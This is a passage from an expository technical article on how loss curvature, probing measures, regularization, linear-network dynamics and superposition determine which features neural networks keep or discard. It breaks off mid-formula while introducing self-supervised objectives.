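# Loss curvature and what neural networks keep or discard in their representations

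## What it means to keep a feature, and what curvature measures

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. Training adjusts the weights, the multipliers inside the layers, until the loss, a number that measures error on the training examples, becomes small. Some properties of the input survive through the layers and others disappear. A network that sorts photographs by animal, for example, may keep the background colour through to its last layers or discard it. One family of explanations for which properties survive appeals to the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises as one moves away from the trained solution in some direction. Both "survive" and "curvature" have more than one definition, and the answer can depend on which definitions are used.

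A representation is the activations of a chosen layer as a function of the input. A feature is a property of the input, or the direction in input or activation space that carries it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, made synthetic images of objects that differed in colour, texture and shape, and trained image networks to report all three features at once. In plain convolutional networks, colour accounted for the most variation in the activations near the output. In residual networks, where shortcut connections add a layer's input to its output, shape accounted for the most, although both designs learned shape most slowly. Both designs learned to report all three features, so a feature that accounts for less of the variation has not necessarily been lost.

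### Three measures of keeping

A network keeps a feature at a layer if some decoder can recover it from the layer's activations, and discards it if none can. Researchers test this by fitting a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict the feature from the activations. The ideal form of this test uses mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another. Each layer computes its activations from earlier ones, so information about the input can only stay the same or fall through the network. Later layers can't restore what a layer has discarded unless a shortcut goes around it.

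A fitted probe only estimates this. It may be too simple to read a feature that is present, or it may succeed by reading something correlated with the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A successful probe also doesn't prove that training put the feature there, since Lampinen and colleagues could read a simple feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

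Another measure is the feature's share of the variance. The regression now runs the other way, from the feature's value to the activations:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predicted activations) / (total variance of the activations)

An R² of 0.5 means that the feature accounts for half of all the variation in the layer.

The remaining measure is whether later layers use the feature. Testing this requires an intervention, which means altering the feature in the activations, running the rest of the network, and observing how the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) intervenes by erasing the feature. For example, it removes part-of-speech information from a language model's representation of a word and records how the model's word predictions change.

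These measures can disagree in practice. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained on 32 binary inputs to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly on new data, yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one around 5%. When the experimenters pushed the activations along the hard feature's direction, the output for that feature flipped and the other output stayed the same. This took a much smaller push than flipping the easy feature did. Looking only at the main axes of variation would therefore have missed a feature that the network used.

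A feature can also be decodable but useless for the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense with roughly 80% accuracy (chance was 50%), about as well as from models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the researchers used random vectors instead, in models trained on the ordinary data, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%.

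Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that splits an image into patches and counts the objects in it. They found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could decode and what affected the model's answer. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with those from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the same replacement changed the answer from one to two. The middle-layer patches must therefore have carried some information about the count that a linear probe could not read well. The study used one model and toy images, so it shows that such mismatches can happen, but not how common they are.

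Partial overlap may be the more common case in large language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in the model Gemma-2-9B and split the activations into many sparsely active directions. Only about 12% of the directions with the most weight in the probe were also among those the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. Removing directions from this overlap flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing directions that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% and removing random directions flipped 1%.

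A model's final scores, computed just before it answers, can contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a model always picks class zero, even though the correct label can be decoded exactly from the score it computes for the other class.

### Three meanings of compression

Writers on this subject often say that networks compress, but they mean different things. Input compression is a fall in the mutual information between the input and the representation. Activation contraction means a layer maps nearby inputs closer together, so the representation responds less to small changes in the input. Weight compression means the weights take fewer bits to describe at a given loss.

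Simple cases show that contraction, input compression and weight compression are different properties. Multiplying every activation by 0.01 contracts the representation a hundredfold but loses no information if there is no noise, because multiplying by 100 reverses it. Replacing a brightness value with its sign discards most of the bits, but it moves two nearly equal values on either side of zero far apart. A network that copies its input has a very short description but keeps all the information in the input. The information bottleneck objective is to keep as few bits about the input as possible for a given number of bits about the target, so it concerns only input compression. Evidence for weight compression or contraction does not support it without a further argument.

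### The curvature of the loss

Fix the architecture and the training data. Every setting of the weights then has a loss, and the loss as a function of all the weights is the loss landscape. Its gradient g is the list of slopes, one per weight, and training moves against it. For a small step d away from weights w,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum g is zero and H alone describes how the loss rises nearby. The curvature along a direction v of unit length is vᵀHv. The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it acts as plain multiplication by a number, the eigenvalue, and that number is the curvature along the eigenvector. Sharpness is the trace of the Hessian at a minimum, which equals the sum of all the eigenvalues; a flat minimum is one with low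 sharpness.

Most eigenvalues in trained networks are close to zero and a few are large and positive, according to the literature review in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026). Negative eigenvalues are also common, so training often ends at a point that is not strictly a minimum.

Curvature depends on which examples the loss is averaged over. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* points out that the loss on a single memorized example is sharp, because a small change to the relevant weights ruins the recall, but the loss averaged over the whole data set is flat in those same weights. In an invented example, a direction with curvature 50 on one example in a thousand and zero on the rest has an average curvature of 0.05, one-twentieth that of a direction with curvature 1 on every example.

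The weights affect the loss only through the network's outputs z. Applying the chain rule twice therefore splits the Hessian, for each example, into two parts:

H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. S holds the second derivatives of the example's loss ℓ with respect to the outputs. JᵀSJ is the Gauss-Newton part, which is what the Hessian would be if the outputs depended linearly on the weights. The sum is the remainder. Each of its terms multiplies the slope of the loss in one output, ∂ℓ/∂zₖ, by that output's curvature with respect to the weights. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) note in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* that the remainder vanishes where the model fits the data exactly, because every slope is then zero. With squared error, each slope is the prediction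 minus the label. The remainder also vanishes for any model that is linear in its weights.

Many studies drop the remainder, but Dauphin and colleagues warn against doing so during training. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which brings the Hessian into every update. Without the penalty, networks built with two common activation functions, ReLU and its smooth relative GELU, reached the same accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, 76.8%. The penalty raised accuracy for GELU and lowered it for ReLU. The remainder explains this difference well, unlike the Gauss-Newton part, because much of the remainder depends on the second derivative of the activation function, which is zero almost everywhere for ReLU.

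The Fisher information matrix gives another way to compute the Gauss-Newton part. It is the average of qqᵀ over inputs and over labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities, where q is the gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, q = Jᵀr, where r is the gradient of the same log-probability with respect to the outputs, so the Fisher matrix is the average of Jᵀ(rrᵀ)J. By a standard identity, rrᵀ averaged over the model's own labels equals the average second derivative of the negative log-probability with respect to the outputs. If S does not depend on the label, that average is S, and the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton part. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) states this condition and notes that squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, both meet it. Near a good fit,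 the Fisher matrix therefore approximates the Hessian, and computing it takes only first derivatives. Tools such as K-FAC, which approximates curvature for large networks, build on this.

The labels in the recipe must come from the model. Using the recorded labels instead gives a different matrix, called the empirical Fisher. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) discusses its shortcomings.

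### Curvature in weights, in activations and in inputs

The loss has separate Hessians with respect to a network's weights, the activations of a hidden layer and the input, and the split above works for all three. For a hidden layer h, let B be the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to h, which is a product of the weight matrices and activation slopes of the layers in between. At an exact fit, the curvature of the loss with respect to h is BᵀSB, which is the output's curvature S stretched or shrunk by the later layers.

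Suppose a hidden layer has two units and the output is z = 3h₁ + 0.1h₂, with loss ½(z − y)². Then S = 1, and the curvature is 9 along h₁ and 0.01 along h₂. Raising h₁ by 0.1 and lowering h₂ by 3 leaves the output unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero. At a good fit, activation curvature tracks the third measure of keeping, use by later layers. It does not limit the other two measures, so h₂ may vary enormously from input to input and a probe may read it perfectly.

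Weight curvature mixes in something else. Let a layer compute a = Wh, and change W by a small multiple of uvᵀ. The layer's output then moves along u, by an amount proportional to v·h. For one example the resulting Gauss-Newton curvature is

(v·h)² × (curvature of the loss along u in a)

and the curvature on the data set is the average of this product. A weight direction can therefore be flat because later layers hardly respond along u, or because the incoming activations hardly vary along v. People who infer from a flat weight direction that the network has no use for a feature have only the former in mind.

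### What low curvature does to a weight

Take a loss with three weights, whose optimal values are m₁, m₂ and m₃:

L = ½ [10(w₁ − m₁)² + 1(w₂ − m₂)² + 0.01(w₃ − m₃)²]

The curvatures are 10, 1 and 0.01, and the sharpness is 11.01. If every optimal value is 1, leaving w₁ at zero raises the loss by 5, and leaving w₃ at zero raises it by 0.005.

Now add a weight penalty ½α(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²), which pulls every weight towards zero. For a weight with curvature c the new minimum satisfies c(w − m) + αw = 0, so

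w = m × c/(c + α)

Ghodsi derives the same factor for a general Hessian in the lecture slides *Deep Learning*, with one factor per eigenvector. At α = 0.1, the steepest weight keeps 99% of its optimal value and the flattest keeps 9%. The factors sum to 1.99, which is the effective number of parameters, so the penalty has nearly removed one of the three weights.

Stopping early has a similar effect without any penalty. If all weights start at zero and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies a weight's error by 1 − 0.1c, where c is its curvature. The weight with curvature 10 reaches its optimum in one step. The weight with curvature 0.01 keeps 99.9% of its error at each step, so about 90% remains after 100 steps, and halving it takes almost 700. A larger step size helps only a little, because above 0.2 the weight with curvature 10 diverges.

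| Curvature | Share of optimal value with penalty α = 0.1 | Share after 100 steps of size 0.1, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, explain why the columns look alike. For linear regression, training for a time t (the number of steps times the step size) behaves much like a penalty of strength 1/t, and here t = 10. The match is loose in the middle of the table, but they prove that with infinitesimal steps, the early-stopped solution's expected error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of the penalized one.

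So far, low curvature has gone with low importance because all three optimal values were equal. In linear regression, low curvature need not mean low importance. With prediction w·x and squared error, the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ. If the inputs are centred and uncorrelated, the curvature for each weight is the variance of its input and does not depend on the target.

Let x₁ have variance 10 and no relation to the target, let x₂ be independent of it with variance 0.01, and let the target be 10x₂. The feature that determines the target now lies in the flat direction. Under the same penalty of 0.1, its weight reaches 0.91 instead of 10, and about 83% of the target's variance remains unexplained. The useless input has a thousand times the curvature and gets a weight of zero. Much of this depends on units. If x₂ is measured in units one-tenth the size, its variance becomes 1, and the same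 penalty leaves less than 1% of the target's variance unexplained. With no penalty and enough training, the regression reaches the right weight in either unit.

The shrunken feature can still be recovered. The penalized prediction is 0.91x₂, so dividing it by 0.91 gives x₂ exactly. The penalty reduced the feature's influence on the output without making it less decodable. The feature could be lost only if something else, such as noise or other features that share the same activations, obscured the weaker signal.

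### How strong a claim about curvature

The claim that curvature determines which features a network keeps has three versions, and each needs different evidence. The weakest is that curvature predicts what a network keeps. A correlation across features or across networks is enough to support this, though a third factor, such as the variance of the inputs, might produce the correlation. A stronger version is that curvature causes the selection. Testing this requires changing the curvature while holding the data, the architecture and the starting weights as fixed as possible, then checking whether the kept features change. The strongest version is that curvature is sufficient, so that once we know it, the starting weights, the order of learning and the architecture add no information about which features the network keeps.

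The strongest claim is false for weight curvature in linear regression, because two problems with the same inputs and different targets have identical Hessians but different solutions. Deep networks are a less clear case. Their Jacobians depend on the learned weights, which depend on the target, so curvature measured after training could in principle contain the missing information about the target. That curvature would then partly result from what the network had learned, which would make it a poor candidate for the cause.

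There are four competing views on these questions. In the curvature view, training favours the features along which the objective curves most, and the network loses the others because of a penalty, limited time or limited capacity. In the information bottleneck view, what a network keeps reflects a tradeoff between bits about the input and bits about the target. In the description-length view, storing weights precisely takes bits, and a feature drops out when it would need many of them for a small reduction in loss. In the fourth view, what a network keeps depends on the course of training itself: where the weights start, which features the network learns early, and what the architecture makes easy to compute.

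## The view that curvature selects features, in models that can be solved exactly

The curvature view is most convincing in linear networks, which have no activation functions. These networks can only compute linear functions of their input, but their loss landscapes still have saddle points, where the loss curves downwards in some directions and upwards in others. The mathematics is simple enough that we can calculate, for each feature, the curvature at the start of training and what the network finally keeps.

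### The linear autoencoder

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer that is narrower than the input. In the linear version, an encoder matrix W₁ maps the input to k hidden units, a decoder matrix W₂ maps these back, and training minimizes the squared reconstruction error. The best network keeps the top k principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions in which the data vary most, and drops the others. Baldi and Hornik (1989) described every point where the gradient is zero, according to *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019). If all k hidden units are in use at such a point, the network keeps some set of k principal components. The set with the largest variances is a minimum, and every other set is a saddle.

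A small case shows how curvature produces this. Let the data have three principal directions with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and let there be one hidden unit, which carries a direction with variance v. Rotating the unit by an angle θ towards a direction with variance v′ changes the error to

(total variance) − v cos²θ − v′ sin²θ

and the second derivative of this at θ = 0 is 2(v − v′). If the unit carries the direction with variance 1, the curvature is −6 towards the direction with variance 4 and +1.5 towards the one with variance 0.25. A small nudge is then enough to send the network towards the direction with variance 4. Once it is there, the two curvatures are 6 and 7.5, and it stays.

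The hidden unit doesn't respond to the dropped directions, so if they are independent of the kept direction, no probe can recover them. With several hidden units, the loss doesn't determine what share of the variance each kept feature takes up, because the encoder can stretch or mix the hidden units in any invertible way and the decoder can undo it.

An autoencoder is an easy case for the curvature view because its task is to reproduce the input, so the variance of a direction is also its importance. The linear regression in the previous section was a hard case because its curvature was the variance of the input and did not depend on the target. With a second layer of weights, the curvature does depend on the target.

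### A threshold in a two-layer network

Let a network compute W₂W₁x, with squared loss and a penalty of ½α times the sum of all squared weights. Assume the inputs are whitened, meaning every input direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) splits such a network's task into separate features. Each feature pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its strength s is the covariance between the two (a singular value of the input-output covariance matrix).

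Let a be the weight from the feature's input direction to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its output direction. Up to a constant, the feature's part of the loss is

ℓ(a, b) = ½(s − ab)² + ½α(a² + b²)

At a = b = 0 the second derivative with respect to either weight alone is α, and the mixed derivative is −s. The Hessian is therefore

H = [[α, −s], [−s, α]]

Its eigenvalues at zero weights are α − s, for raising both weights together, and α + s, for raising one and lowering the other. If s is greater than α, α − s is negative, so zero is a saddle and the feature grows from any small initial weights that are not exactly equal and opposite. If s is smaller than α, zero is a minimum and small weights shrink back to it.

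The end point follows from setting both derivatives to zero, which gives b(s − ab) = αa and a(s − ab) = αb. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b shows that a² = b². A nonzero solution then requires s − ab = α, so the final strength is

ab = s − α

when s exceeds α, and zero otherwise. With α = 0.5, three features of strength 3, 1 and 0.2 come out as follows. The last column gives the result for a network with a single layer of weights and the same penalty.

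| Strength s | Lowest curvature at zero | Final strength, two layers | Final strength, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.13 |

The single layer shrinks every feature by the same factor, 1/(1 + α), because every curvature is 1. The two-layer network subtracts the same amount, α, from every feature and removes the weakest one entirely.

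In the two-layer network, the curvature at zero weights depends on s, and therefore on the target. This answers one objection from the previous section, that two regression problems with the same inputs and different targets have the same Hessian. The dependence on the target comes entirely from the remainder, the part of the Hessian that many studies drop. At zero weights, a small change to any single weight does not change the outputs, so the Jacobian, the Gauss-Newton part and the Fisher matrix are all zero and cannot be used to distinguish the three features.

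Decodability, share of variance and later use, the three measures of whether a feature is kept, also agree here. The hidden layer carries a feature with weight a and the output reads it with weight b, where a² = b² = s − α. The feature of strength 0.2 is absent from the hidden layer, so it is neither decodable nor used. The other two account for 83% and 17% of the hidden layer's variance, and the output also uses the larger one more.

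Curvature measured after training also ranks the features. At the solution, the curvature for raising both weights together is 2(s − α), which is twice the feature's final strength, or 5 and 1 for the two surviving features. But this curvature is a result of learning, so only the curvature at the start can be the reason these features were selected.

The same analysis applies to autoencoders. If the input direction has variance v instead of 1, the same steps give a final strength of (s − α)/v. An autoencoder's target is its input, so s = v, and the network scales the direction by 1 − α/v, or drops it if v is below α. Kunin and colleagues prove this for the full matrices. They note that all information in the dropped directions is lost, no matter how many data points there are. They also trained autoencoders on synthetic data with twenty principal directions, under many penalty strengths,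 and the measured factors matched the predicted curves.

The threshold comes from penalizing the two layers separately. When Kunin and colleagues penalized the product W₂W₁ instead, the factor was v/(v + α), which is familiar from regression and never reaches zero. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) gives each hidden unit its own penalty, which replaces α in the factor without changing its form. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (2022) reports that stability at zero also determines which features survive in some linear self-supervised models. The information bottleneck has similar thresholds for Gaussian data.

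### Without a penalty, curvature sets only the order

With α = 0 the lowest curvature at zero is −s, which is negative for every feature the target depends on. All of them grow, and they differ only in speed. Under gradient descent with very small steps the weights follow

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is one over the learning rate. If a and b start equal, the strength u = ab obeys

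τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, and it levels off as it approaches s. Integrating from a small starting value ε to within ε of the end gives Saxe and colleagues' learning time,

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

For τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the features of strength 3, 1 and 0.2 take about 2.7, 6.9 and 26.5 units of time to learn. Stopping at t = 7 would leave the first two almost fully learned and the third at 8% of its strength. Given enough time, though, the network learns the third completely, so in this model curvature determines which features the network has at a given moment but not which it has in the end.

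Stopping early doesn't remove a feature from the hidden layer either. At t = 7, the layer's weight on the weakest feature is about 0.12, up from 0.03 at the start, so without noise the feature can be decoded throughout.

The staggered order depends on having two layers. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) compares the two-layer network with a single layer of weights, in which every feature approaches its final strength at the same rate. In one example, the network must predict properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, such as being able to move or having petals. The distinction between animals and plants explains more of the training data than the distinction between birds and fish, so it has a larger s and the two-layer network learns it first.

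These formulas hold exactly for special starting weights that keep the features from interacting. Saxe and colleagues (2013) compared the formulas with simulations that started from small random weights, using 32 input patterns whose 1,000 output values came from a branching tree. The predicted curves were close to those of both the linear network and a network with tanh activations, though the researchers expected the match with nonlinear networks to vary from problem to problem.

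A narrow hidden layer restores real selection even without a penalty. Saxe and colleagues show that when the layer has room for only N features, every fixed point of training is unstable except the one that holds the N strongest. This is the autoencoder result with covariance in place of variance. The cutoff is now a feature's rank rather than a fixed strength.

### Deeper networks, unscaled inputs and other starting points

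The test at zero weights fails once the network has a third layer of weights. The feature's part of the loss is then ½(s − abc)² + ½α(a² + b² + c²), and every mixed second derivative contains a factor of a, b or c, so it is zero when the weights are zero. The Hessian at that point is α times the identity matrix, whatever s is. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) prove in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* that zero is always a local minimum for networks with a single output and two or more hidden layers.

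In the three-layer network with α = 0.5, the loss for the feature of strength 3 has a curvature of +0.5 at zero in all three weights. By the earlier test, the network should ignore this feature. Yet the loss at zero is 4.5, while a solution that keeps the feature at strength 2.64 has a loss of about 1.5. Whether training finds that solution depends on where the weights start. The feature of strength 1, which kept half its strength in the two-layer network, now has no nonzero solution. The curvature at zero predicts which features the best solution keeps in the two-layer network, where both depend on whether s exceeds α, but not in the three-layer network.

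Ziyin and colleagues point out that when a task has a weak signal, common ways of setting a deep network's initial weights can place it inside the region from which training falls back to zero. They also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with increasing weight decay (a penalty on squared weights). Above some level of decay, its accuracy fell to that of a model that has learned nothing, which never happened to a linear regression. This fits the idea of a threshold, but the collapse of a whole network doesn't show that single features disappear one by one in order of strength.

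Without a penalty, adding layers makes the loss flatter where the weights are zero. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) derives the Hessian at the saddles of a network with any number of layers. If exactly two of a feature's weights are zero, the curvatures are plus and minus the feature's strength times the product of its other weights. If more than two are zero, the curvature for that feature is zero in every direction, and strong and weak features then differ only in derivatives above the second.

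The threshold has the same form whether or not the inputs are whitened. At zero weights the network's output is zero, so the variance of the inputs doesn't enter the Hessian, and the lowest curvature is still α minus the largest covariance strength. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, for a single output with equal penalties on both layers and any distribution of inputs, the zero network is the best network exactly when the length of the vector E[xy], the average of input times target, is at most α. The final strengths are harder to find, because with correlated inputs of unequal variance they are roots of a high-order polynomial that in general has no closed-form solution.

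The threshold does depend on the units of the inputs. In the previous section's regression example, the input x₂ had variance 0.01 and determined the target, y = 10x₂. Its covariance with y is 0.1, so under a penalty of 0.5 the two-layer network learns nothing. If x₂ is measured in units one-tenth the size, its variance and its covariance with the target are both 1, and the network keeps it at half strength. So s depends on both how informative a feature is and how large its values are.

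The useless high-variance input in that example, x₁, is no longer a problem for the curvature view, because its covariance with the target is zero. Its curvature at zero weights is therefore α in every direction, and any starting weight on it decays. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) proves more generally that, with weight decay, the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs shrink to zero exponentially in linear networks. The same is true of networks with ReLU activations (which set negative numbers to zero) if training uses one example at a time.

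These results assume that the weights start close to zero. From the equations above, ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − ab)/τ, and a² − b² stays constant during training. Therefore, if one layer starts with large weights, the network learns every feature quickly and at nearly the same speed. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) studies this case in deep linear networks.

When activations are nonlinear, a network trained from small weights may not keep escaping saddles until it reaches a minimum. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) analyses a regression problem in which training from small weights nearly always ends at a saddle of the penalized loss. Some neurons at that saddle have weights of exactly zero. Small changes to them along directions of negative curvature would lower the penalty without raising the error, but training has already converged.

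*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the linear results to feature learning in ReLU networks by treating these networks as assemblies of linear modules, each with dynamics of the kind that Saxe and colleagues solved. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies trained deep linear classifiers and proves that variation within classes, relative to variation between them, shrinks by about a constant factor at every layer. Differences between two examples of the same class have zero strength in the terms used here, because they have no covariance with the class label. The proof requires nearly orthogonal inputs, and it assumes that the trained weights are balanced across layers, small in norm and close to low rank, without deriving this from curvature.

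They also tested how well linear layers can replace nonlinear ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared a network of eight ReLU layers with one of three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones. In both networks, the early layers made the classes almost perfectly separable by a linear probe, and in later layers the activations occupied fewer and fewer dimensions. Linear theory may therefore describe the later layers of a classifier fairly well, but it cannot describe the early layers, which make the classes separable. The drop in dimension also shows only that the activations contract, not necessarily that the network compresses its input.

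### More features than dimensions

A linear network never gains by keeping more features than its hidden layer has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a single ReLU at the output is enough to change this. Their inputs are lists of n independent features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes them into m hidden dimensions and tries to recover them:

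h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the column Wᵢ of the matrix W is its direction in the hidden layer. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the false signal that one feature causes in the reconstruction of another when their directions are not perpendicular. In the linear model, an extra feature always increases the second sum by at least as much as it reduces the first. With the ReLU, if only one feature is active and its overlap with another direction is negative, the false signal is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so it adds nothing to the loss. The network can then store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

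The simplest case has two features and one hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues compare three arrangements: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store them as opposites with W = [1, −1]. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the importances be 1 and I. A network that ignores the second feature does best by outputting that feature's average, which gives a loss of I times the feature's variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). Storing the features as opposites reconstructs both exactly unless both are active. Then each reconstruction is off by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the loss is p²(1 + I)/6. Comparing these two losses, then repeating the comparison with the features swapped, gives the borders in this table.

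| How often each feature is active | Network ignores the second feature if its importance is below | Network drops the first feature if the second's importance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 197 |

The two features share the dimension in the region between the borders. Sharing never lowers the loss if both features are always active, but if each is active a tenth of the time, the network stores even a feature with 6% of the other's importance. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many settings, with importances from 0.1 to 10 and activity from 1% to 100%, and found the same three regions with sharp borders.

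When two features share a hidden dimension, how well they can be decoded depends on how often both are active. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, which determines both features when one of them is zero but cannot separate them when both are active. If each feature is independently active on 10% of inputs, both are active on one input in a hundred.

At the borders, two arrangements have equal loss, and the best network jumps from one to the other. The curvature around either arrangement doesn't predict this jump. In a related model with five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving between arrangements and often ends in one that isn't the best, so they trained each model several times and used the run with the lowest loss. The features a single run keeps can therefore depend on its starting weights as well as on the loss.

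Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turn the choice between ignoring, sharing and dedicating into an allocation problem. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

which is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others, ½ for each of two opposite features of equal length, and by convention 0 for one with no weights. The capacities add up to at most the number of hidden dimensions. If more capacity never raises the loss, the best allocation follows the rule by which an economist would divide a budget. All features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, −∂L/∂Cᵢ. A feature with a dimension of its own has a marginal benefit at or above that common level even at full capacity, and an ignored feature has one at or below it even at zero.

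To get exact numbers, Scherlis and colleagues use a network with quadratic activations that has to compute a weighted sum of squared inputs, Σ vᵢxᵢ². The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The result depends on their kurtosis k, the average of x⁴, which is large for features that are rarely active. From their solution, the marginal benefit of capacity for a feature with importance v is

2[(k − 1)v / ((k − 3)C + 2)]²

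For k above 3 this falls as C rises. At k = 18, which corresponds to a uniformly distributed feature that is active a tenth of the time, the first sliver of capacity is worth 72 times as much as the last, so it pays to give a little to many features. For k below 3 the benefit rises with C, and the best policy is to give whole dimensions to the most important features and nothing to the rest. With importances of 3, 1 and 0.2, the formulas give these capacities:

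| Importance | One dimension, k below 3 | One dimension, k = 18 | Two dimensions, k below 3 | Two dimensions, k = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

In this account, the sign of the loss's curvature with respect to capacity, not the weights, determines whether features share dimensions at all. Which features get capacity depends on the marginal benefit of giving it to them, which is a slope of the loss rather than a curvature. The superposition results therefore support the broad idea that the shape of the loss selects features, but not the narrower claim that a high-curvature weight direction marks a kept feature.

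The two toy models produce the same three outcomes but allocate capacity differently. In the quadratic model, a feature's capacity changes smoothly as its importance rises, while in the model of Elhage and colleagues many features stay at a capacity of about ½ because they settle into opposite pairs. Scherlis and colleagues also found that when six features share three dimensions in the second model, a feature can remain in superposition even if it is orders of magnitude more important than any other. Importance and sparsity are therefore not enough to predict the allocation without knowing the architecture.

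*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a version of the ReLU model with 100 features and 20 hidden units to study robustness, the ability to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors. Superposition and robustness affected each other, so requiring a network to be robust can change how it divides its dimensions among features.

### Correlated features

Both superposition models begin with independent features. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that are always active together but have unrelated values. The networks tended to give such features perpendicular directions, or to place them side by side if there wasn't enough room. When there wasn't room even for that, a network stored the sum of the two features and discarded their difference. The networks gave features that never occur together opposite directions, where they interfere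 least.

This merging depended on sparsity. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, all six features stayed separate if they were active less than about 5% of the time. One pair merged at 5 to 15%, two pairs at 15 to 20%, and all three between 25 and 50%. Above that, the solution approached ordinary principal components.

A linear autoencoder with a penalty of 0.5 keeps two independent features of variance 1, each scaled by a factor of 0.5. If the features instead have a correlation of 0.8, the principal directions are their scaled sum, with variance 1.8, and their scaled difference, with variance 0.2. The network keeps the sum, scaled by a factor of 0.72, but discards the difference because its variance is below the penalty. A linear probe on the hidden layer would still recover 90% of the variance of either feature, because each is strongly correlated with the sum. Someone who tested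 only for the two original features would therefore conclude that the network had kept both, even though it had discarded the difference between them.

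## How the choice of training objective changes which features are kept

If the shape of the loss selects features, changing the loss while keeping the data fixed should change which features a network keeps. This is easy to test in self-supervised learning, which trains on unlabelled data, because several objectives can use the same images. Most of these objectives start from views, which are copies of an image altered by augmentations such as cropping, blurring, recolouring or hiding part of the image.

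Let f be the encoder, whose output is the representation, and g a second network. Let x and x′ be two views of one image, and χ a view of another image. The three main losses, averaged over images, are

Reconstruction: ‖g(f(x′)) − x‖²

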